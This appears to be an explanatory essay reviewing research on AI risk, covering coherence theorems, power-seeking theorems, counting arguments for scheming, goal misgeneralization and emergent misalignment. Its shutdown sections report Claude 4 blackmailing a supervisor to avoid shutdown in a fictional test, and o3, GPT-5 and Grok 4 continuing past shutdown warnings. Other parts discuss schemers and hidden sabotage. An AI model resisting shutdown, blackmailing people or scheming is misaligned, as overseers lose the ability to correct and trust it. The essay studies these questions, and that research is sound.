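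Suppose a model tries a programming task ten times and a test checks its code. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the right result is always 1. If the model passes seven times, its average is 0.7. The bias is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. Seven results are 0.3 above the average and three are 0.7 below it, so the variance is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. The same calculation for other results gives:

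| Passes in ten trials | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With a single pass-or-fail test, the random share equals the pass rate, so a better model looks more random. With many tests, the share also depends on whether the model fails the same ones each time. A model that fails the same 30% of tests every time has a random share of 0%, while one that fails each test 30% of the time has a random share of 70%.

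The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula based on the probabilities of the answers. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were again more random, so the arithmetic in the table can't explain the difference.

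An unusually long answer may be a sign that the model has already made a mistake, so it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes random errors. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the random share of their errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, the random share of errors was smaller in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these transformers got larger, their average result approached the lowest point faster than the spread of their results shrank.

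Averaging several answers reduces random error. If we average three attempts in the example with seven passes, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.07 and the random share of the error falls from 70% to about 44%. But an AI agent often can't undo an action in the real world and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence is limited because most of their tasks have known right answers, and a mistake on a science question is weak evidence about a model's goals. Their measure, the share of a model's error that is random, can also hide deliberate behaviour. A model that sabotaged its work in one attempt out of ten would score 90%, however carefully it planned the sabotage. The researchers note that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could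 come to dominate as models improve. Although errors become more random on longer tasks, the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly since 2019, so newer models must be better at staying on course.

### Is this the coherence in the theorems?

The experiments on preferences avoid Shah's objection because the researchers decide beforehand what counts as an outcome. The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a similar test that uses shopping decisions. Suppose a model has 10 to spend each time:

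| Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Model buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and had money left over. The first choice therefore implies that it prefers the basket with more pears, and the second implies the opposite. No utility function that depends only on the fruit and always rises with more of it fits both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of such choices fits some utility function of this kind exactly when the set contains no contradiction like this one.

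The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires much more, because its axioms cover every possible lottery. No finite set of choices can violate the continuity axiom, so no experiment can fully test it. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms in language models, and that the models violated them less when they reasoned more. He also reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) built money pumps that worked on language models.

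Mazeika and colleagues' format also makes incomplete preferences hard to detect, since a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't decline to compare. They count a firmer preference as a sign of completeness, but a model with a preferential gap might still pick the same option every time. To find gaps, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice, much as Ajayi and colleagues did with their ladders.

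It is also unclear whose preferences these are, because a language model can play many roles, and its answers as a biologist need not agree with its answers as an economist. Andrews therefore recommends testing coherence within one role at a time. But the usual arguments about AI risk require preferences that stay stable across roles and guide a long series of actions.

Consistent answers can also come from knowledge alone. A model that ranks cities by population will produce hardly any cycles, but we wouldn't conclude that it wants cities to be large. Similarly, a model could learn from its training text how good or bad people generally consider each outcome, and report that ranking when asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities are more alike, and suggest this is because their pretraining data overlaps. Their question about the painting is closer to a decision, but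 the model still only has to name a painting.

Later training probably also contributes. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained passed 10.1% of the tests, while the finished model passed 79.5% without reasoning. The method may explain part of this gap, because the researchers inferred the first model's preferences from its output probabilities, where even a tiny drop counts as a failure. A fairer comparison would use the same method on checkpoints from each stage of training.

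Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews proposes penalizing a model during training whenever its choices violate the axioms, which would not require specifying what the model should want. If this worked, the model would be coherent because its developers trained it to be, so its coherence would not be evidence that intelligence produces coherence by itself. Andrews also warns that such a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals.

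## Do theorems about power-seeking cover trained models?

A coherent agent could have almost any goal, but if the thesis of instrumental convergence is true, we can still predict some of its behaviour. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless their developers took steps to prevent it. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that proves theorems will both achieve less if someone switches them off.

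Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) combines this thesis with the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are true, we can't count on a very intelligent system to have goals that keep it from pursuing power. The argument doesn't assume that training rewards survival. A network could resist shutdown because it has a task to finish and can work out that it won't finish if someone turns it off.

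### Useful, likely or catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful, but Thorstad argues that this implies much less than people suppose. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And most people who want more money don't want to rule the world.

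These examples show that an agent might not pursue something useful to it, but they all come from humans, whose concern for others has its own evolutionary history. We can't infer from them how often an AI system would hold back. Thorstad expects language models to learn similar scruples from human text. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The model evidently has the relevant concepts, but its answer is weak evidence about what a model would do during a long task with real opportunities to gain power.

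### A theorem about four end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of the second claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate their method, suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button shuts the agent down for good. The right button opens a corridor with doors to a library, a garden and a workshop, and the agent stays forever in whichever room it enters. Its reward depends only on where it ends up.

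Let the four rewards be 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four end states, and an agent that wants the most reward will always head for the 10:

| Where the 10 is | Number of assignments | Best button |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Left |
| Library | 6 | Right |
| Garden | 6 | Right |
| Workshop | 6 | Right |

The right button is best in 18 of the 24 cases, or three quarters, and the same is true for any four different numbers. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of each of the three rooms in turn gives three different assignments in which the right button is best.

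Turner and colleagues proved similar results for much larger environments. Their results apply when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with the states relabelled. Among all the shuffled versions of a reward function, at least as many favour the action with more futures as favour the other. In Pac-Man, for example, a player next to a ghost may be able to die at once or go on to thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

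In these theorems, a state's power is how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. In our example, suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then worth 1/2 on average, while the best of three rooms is worth 3/4, so the corridor gives the agent more power. Power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it to save the whales.

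### Why a trained policy may not fit

The proof assumes that the agent always takes the best action for its reward function. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, because it changes a policy only in response to what happens in training. If the policy never pressed the right button in training, it could not have learned from reward what was behind the doors. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expected their main conclusions to generalize. Turner has since written on his website, TurnTrout, that he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

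The proof also counts every shuffled reward function equally, whether or not anyone would train an agent on it. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers. If they assign the reward of 10 to shutdown, the other 18 assignments have no bearing on what the best policy will do. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

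Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Giving him many more ways to harm her, such as blackmail or murder, hardly makes him more likely to choose one.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states that the agent can never leave. If our left button led to ten rooms where the agent could only count sheep, ten of the 13 end states would be on the left, and the same reasoning would favour the left button in about 77% of cases. We could reply that a sensible agent would value all ten rooms about equally, but that reply relies on facts about the agent's values as well as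 on counting.

If we treat the whole text so far as a language model's state, and the conversation never ends, every possible next word leads to the same number of possible continuations. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a preference for any of them. To predict that the model will avoid shutdown, we have to assume that it acts to bring about results outside the text, which is a claim about its internal mechanism.

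Even if the theorem applied, it would mostly support a prediction about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense.

### From optimal agents to retargetable training

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that theorems about power-seeking don't require the agent to be optimal. They call a decision process retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown can be matched with its own three settings that lead to a room. Then at least three times as many settings lead to a room as to shutdown, however the process works internally.

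The theorem covers many systems, including some with no goals. A program that picks one of our four end states at random also avoids shutdown three quarters of the time. So "power-seeking" here means only that a system tends to end up in the larger set of outcomes. The theorem does not apply to a program that always presses the left button, because that program is not retargetable.

To apply the theorem to RL, Turner and Tadepalli treat the reward function as the setting and the trained policy's behaviour as the outcome. One of their examples is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. Suppose an RL algorithm explores well enough to find both. If the key is worth more, the trained policy may stay in the first room, but if we swap the two rewards, it will leave to get the sword. DQN, an RL algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave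 the first room, so no change of reward could retarget it in this way.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable. This is plausible, since developers want methods that can teach a model many different tasks. But the theorem counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely developers are to use them. How easily training can produce each behaviour also matters. If a pretrained language model learns to accept shutdown much more readily than to resist it, swapping the rewards may not reverse its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals, but they describe this as speculation.

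### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes more account of training. It assumes that the agent learns a goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. It represents this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the developers used.

The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other states it has never visited. Its behaviour in training depended only on the states it met there, so changing the rewards of the new states leaves the goal just as compatible with training. The agent can shut down only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly.

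Suppose the agent can move directly to any of three new states and stay there, and each later reward counts for 90% of the one before. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Consider two of the goals the agent might have learned:

| | Reward for shutdown | Rewards in the three states | Value of shutdown | Value of the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 20 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 20 | 15 |
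| After the swap | 1.5 | 20, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 200 |

The agent shuts down if it has the first goal and carries on if it has the second. We could also swap the 20 with the reward of either of the other two states. So for each compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour avoiding it. With n such states instead of three, at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal in training and that every goal compatible with that training is equally likely. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. The last assumption is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. Some of these conditions affect the conclusion directly. If rewards could be negative, for example, an agent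 might choose shutdown to avoid further losses.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result replaces the earlier theorem's idealization, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the weakest assumption is that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. If we gave each new state its own arbitrary reward, we could not use their experience to predict what they would do.

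Thorstad's objection is a good one in the case of today's language models, which learn general features such as theft and permission. Such a model's response to a new shutdown request will probably depend on its responses to similar requests in training. It may still respond badly, because it may have learned the wrong features. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a level during training may have learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. To find out which features a network learned, we need to know its inductive bias, which Krakovna and Kramar's count leaves out.

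### Random goals outside reinforcement learning

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow considers a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, without using the formal framework of reinforcement learning. He finds that the agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. He also argues that disempowering humanity might not keep more options open, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

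The biases may be very small, because Gallow calls a choice favoured if its probability is greater than 1/N, where N is the number of available choices. With 1,000 choices, an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% would count. But he also assumes that how much an agent values one possible world is independent of how much it values any other. Real goals tend to have more structure. For example, an agent that values 1,000 paperclips will probably value 1,001 a little more. Resources could be useful to agents with such goals far more consistently than to agents with random desires.

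Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He considers an expected utility maximizer that chooses between two situations, each offering a set of lotteries over final outcomes. Its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one situation offers all the lotteries of the other and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the agent's options in every direction, it chooses that situation with probability 1. More money, energy or computing power might extend its options in this way by making the agent better at whatever it tries to do.

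Such clear cases are rare, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then predict, in every case, which option an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. The agent's expected utility depends on what kind of goals it has:

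| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent whose goals are easy to satisfy prefers to rule out the worst outcome, while one whose goals are hard to satisfy prefers to raise the chance of the best. So we can't tell which option gives more useful power unless we know which kind of goal is more common.

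The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain almost complete control over what happens. Nearly every expected utility maximizer would want that control, unless it had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected a very good outcome. Whether instrumental convergence helps us predict an AI system's behaviour therefore depends partly on the system's circumstances. We can infer more about a system that could overpower everyone else than about one with many strong rivals.

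Tarsney doubts the usual arguments that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and he doesn't claim that real systems' goals will be close to random. He points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But his theorems don't establish that probability for a trained model, because developers and training data influence its goals.

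### When someone asks an agent to stop

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when its shutdown button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button, provided its preferences are transitive and meet certain other conditions. For example, suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutdown at 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Cutting this chance to 10% raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 9.

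Thorstad replies that a request to stop gives the agent new information. Suppose the request convinces it that carrying on has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −100. Carrying on is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent would prefer shutdown. Thorstad also replies that the agent might care about doing as people ask. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. These replies assume that the agent cares about harm or about people's wishes. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule that out, but training may or may not achieve it.

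Developers could also give an agent a preferential gap by training it to have no preference between a shorter and a longer life. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small RL agents this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game longer. They learned to choose at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that such an agent would still choose at random if the longer game offered far more coins. That may be too much performance to give up for safety, but the experiments show that, at least in a simple world, training can produce a capable agent without the preferences that usually lead agents to resist shutdown.

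### Sixteen checkpoints of OLMo-3

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for signs of instrumental convergence in 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model's developers trained it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RL, in which a program checks the model's solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

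At each checkpoint the model answered the same 76 questions about situations where an AI system might evade shutdown, copy itself, deceive people or do something similar. In one scenario, the model is helping to organize a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend. The question asks what it would do, including any steps that people might not notice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5. They repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column of the table is calculated from the first and gives the agreement there would be if Gemini had flagged no answers at all:

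| Checkpoint | Answers flagged by GPT-4o | Agreement between judges | Agreement if Gemini flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on good answers | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After training on pairs | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

As scored by GPT-4o, the behaviour became more common early in RL and then fell well below its starting level. Between the first checkpoint and the final model, 13 answers were no longer flagged and three were newly flagged. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last.

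But the judges agreed only 68.75% of the time on average, and at every checkpoint their agreement was within four percentage points of what it would be if Gemini had flagged nothing. Gemini therefore probably flagged very few answers, and the rise and fall depends almost entirely on GPT-4o's judgement. Agreement was highest for the final model, and Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this is because its answers were easier to classify. It would also be highest there if Gemini flagged almost nothing and GPT-4o flagged fewer answers than before.

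The limit on answer length may also have distorted the trend, because a model that reasoned at length might have run out of space before it reached a decision. The test leads the model toward misconduct by asking about hidden steps, and it measures only what the model writes about an imagined situation.

The trend, if it is real, counts against the claim that more RL always makes power-seeking more common. It doesn't contradict the original argument that power is useful for many goals, because a model trained to solve mathematics problems that a program checks gains little from extra resources or from avoiding shutdown. Testing that argument would require training tasks in which gaining resources or staying in operation improves the score.

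### Models that kept working

In 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that such results show shutdown resistance in some situations but doubts that they support predictions of catastrophe.

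He examines in more detail an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

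When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they explicitly told it to shut down even if this interrupted its task, and 2% of the time when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad thinks the original result isn't surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown was more than an interruption. He also describes tests from 2025 by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Three leading models stopped resisting when they were told to shut themselves down by continuing to run the command. They also stopped resisting when they were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

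For GPT-5 and o3, confusion about which instruction mattered more is the better explanation, since a single sentence removed nearly all their resistance to shutdown. Confusion explains Grok 4's behaviour less well and hardly explains blackmail. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues used only one kind of task, in which resisting shutdown caused no serious harm.

The test with the replacement system is strong evidence that those three models did not value their own survival for its own sake, because the threat to them was greater than before. But it doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, since an agent that cared only about finishing the problems would also have less reason to resist if it thought a more capable system would finish them. To find out whether a model was determined to finish or only confused about its instructions, researchers could tell it clearly that it must shut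 down and that nobody will complete its task afterwards. A model that had only been confused should comply, while one determined to finish would still have a reason to resist.

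## Can we work out a network's goals by counting the goals that fit its training?

Krakovna and Kramar assumed that every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely. A similar assumption underlies the counting argument that a network has probably learned one of the many unintended goals that fit its training.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). It concerns schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power for some longer-term goal. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, the model has to want gold coins, the reward itself, or something that almost always comes with them. A schemer could want to fill the future with paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers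 would therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

### A case small enough to count

Imagine a network that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. We train it on four of the eight possible cases:

| Inputs | Answer in training | "Copy the first input" | "Do the last two differ?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | No | No | No |
| 0 1 1 | No | No | No |
| 1 0 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
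| 1 1 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 0 1 | – | No | Yes |
| 0 1 0 | – | No | Yes |
| 1 0 0 | – | Yes | No |
| 1 1 1 | – | Yes | No |

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to answer all eight cases, and 2⁴ = 16 of them fit the training answers. If all 16 are equally likely, the network has a 50% chance of getting each new case right, whatever rule we had in mind.

Now suppose the network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is more than 0.5. If each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, there are 125 possible settings, and seven fit the training answers. Four of the seven, such as (1, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 0), copy the first input exactly. The other three, such as (2, −1, −1), match it in three of the four new cases. If we wanted the network to copy the first input, a setting picked at random from the seven would get 25/28, or about 89%, of the new answers right on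 average.

We gave each item equal weight both times, but we counted functions first and then settings of the weights. This network can't represent the rule about the last two inputs. If the developers had wanted that rule, the same seven settings would get only 11% of the new answers right. A network's inductive bias can therefore make it do much better or much worse than chance, depending on which rule the developers intended.

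### Would the argument prove that networks can't generalize?

Belrose and Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that networks never learn anything beyond their training data. One of their examples is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Nearly all of them are useless on new problems, yet trained networks do generalize.

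Networks that fail in this way exist. Belrose and Pope describe how Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some by rewarding networks for doing badly on new data. These networks classified their training examples almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new ones right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

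Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The puzzle has no single answer until we specify how to choose the line. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

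Alex Turner, who proved some of the theorems about power-seeking, makes a related criticism. He thinks advocates of the counting argument count functions when they would need to know how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming. He also thinks nobody understands training well enough to work this out for future models, and he describes the counting in his own theorems as irrelevant. His criticism concerns models that developers pretrain and then lightly adjust with human feedback, and he accepts that deliberately training a model to act as an agent could be more dangerous.

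### More cautious versions

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict count either. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob ate when his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the numbers hardly matter. But if we know nothing about his tastes, Carlsmith thinks we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Similarly, there seem to be many ways for a model to scheme and score well, so he gives scheming a substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

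Belrose and Pope reply that the same vague reasoning would have led us to expect networks to fail on new data. Carlsmith answers that this expectation would have been reasonable before anyone had trained a network. The success of ordinary networks shows that training has a bias, but to conclude that the bias is against schemers, we have to name something that training favours and schemers lack.

More data also affects the two cases differently. In our small example, each new training answer halves the number of functions that fit. But a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that good behaviour doesn't rule out any schemer's goal, because a schemer would behave well too. This makes the count of schemers harder to dismiss, but only once training has produced a model that can plan such a deception.

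Other defenders, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, say that they never meant to count functions. They give more weight to simpler possibilities, usually by halving the weight for each extra bit that it takes to specify one. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits and there are 1,000 unintended goals:

| Length of each unintended goal | Weight of the intended goal | Total weight of the others | Chance of the intended goal |
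|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1,024 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 25 bits | 32 | 1,000 | 3% |

A count that gives simple rules most of the weight correctly predicts that networks generalize. But its conclusion about a network's goals then depends mainly on how many bits each goal takes in a trained network, which nobody knows.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. A capable model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so it only has to pick one out as its goal. Fifty bits are enough to pick one out of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so a schemer's simpler goal might save about 50 parameters out of a trillion. But scheming also takes extra reasoning. If this uses ten of the 10,000 steps a model can take before answering, it takes up 0.1% of the model's computation. He guesses that this extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, which counts against scheming.

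Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming isn't enough to justify a figure that low, so they also appeal to what researchers know about inductive bias. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it gets a chance to escape. This is relevant evidence, but it is unclear how strongly the tendency limits large models, which often have to respond very differently to similar inputs.

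### From simple policies to complex ones

Researchers can observe an inductive bias in small agents. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. They put the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse got more reward if it reached the cheese sooner.

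The mouse's behaviour stayed nearly the same for long periods and then changed quickly:

| Stage | What the mouse did | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was | 30 |
| 2 | Headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 328 |

The complexity measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that suits neural networks. The measure is low when a large volume of nearby parameter settings performs almost as well, so it is one way to make weighting by volume precise.

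Elliott and colleagues derived the stages from a theory about an idealized learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates it after each attempt at the task. After n attempts, the learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of:

n × regret + complexity × ln n

Regret is how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose a policy with complexity 30 has a regret of 0.3, and one with complexity 126 has a regret of 0.2:

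| Attempts | Simple policy | Complex policy | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 507 | 1,070 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 30,345 | 21,451 | Complex |

The learner switches after about 8,700 attempts. Before that, it favours the simple policy even though the complex one earns more.

Gradient descent differs from this idealized learner, and exactly how the two are related is an open problem. But the theory correctly predicted that complexity would jump whenever regret dropped. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that the network kept getting simpler internally after its behaviour had almost stopped changing.

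The stages also depended on the training set-up. A mouse that had only found cheese in the corner went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, there was no corner stage. Some mice also skipped the corner stage when the researchers reduced the penalty for arriving late. So "training prefers simple policies" is too vague to predict what an agent will do unless we also know its data, its rewards and how long it trained.

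### Keys, chests and coins

The mouse that goes to an empty corner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described several cases in 2022. In one game, their agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had fewer keys than chests, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. According to Elliott and colleagues, Langosco's team thought a bias towards simplicity was the most likely cause.

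Researchers trained an agent on game levels with a coin at the end, and it learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that the agent learned to go for the coin once the researchers moved it in a couple of percent of the training levels. Countless strange goals would still have fitted those levels, so counting every goal equally gives no reason to expect such a small change to work.

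Thorstad objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization come from very simple systems. He points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is a good reason not to expect that error from one. But a model can explain a mistake and still make it, and language models have since generalized from their training in ways that surprised experts.

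### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took a safety-trained language model and trained it further on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, although the model was still learning to write insecure code.

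A model trained on, for example, bad medical advice can also start to misbehave on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that surveyed experts failed to predict this effect. Soligo and colleagues asked why the model doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an informal account of the work, explains that it can. When they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, it gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. They found that the broad solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and is more robust to small disturbances.

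It is surprising that being harmful about everything fits medical data better than being harmful only about medicine. A comment on the informal account suggests a reason. The narrow model has to recognize which questions are medical, and it pays a large penalty whenever it misses one. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 0.5, for an average error of 0.69. The narrow model does the same for 98% of medical questions, but it fails to recognize the other 2% and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.0001. Its average error is:

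0.98 × 0.69 + 0.02 × 9.21 ≈ 0.86

Gradient descent would therefore tend towards the broad model, even though nobody rewarded it for harmful answers on other subjects.

Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a less harmful solution by varying the learning rate in several ways, but none produced a clearly better-behaved model that fitted the data equally well. They also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Further training may therefore cause some of the misalignment by weakening the earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

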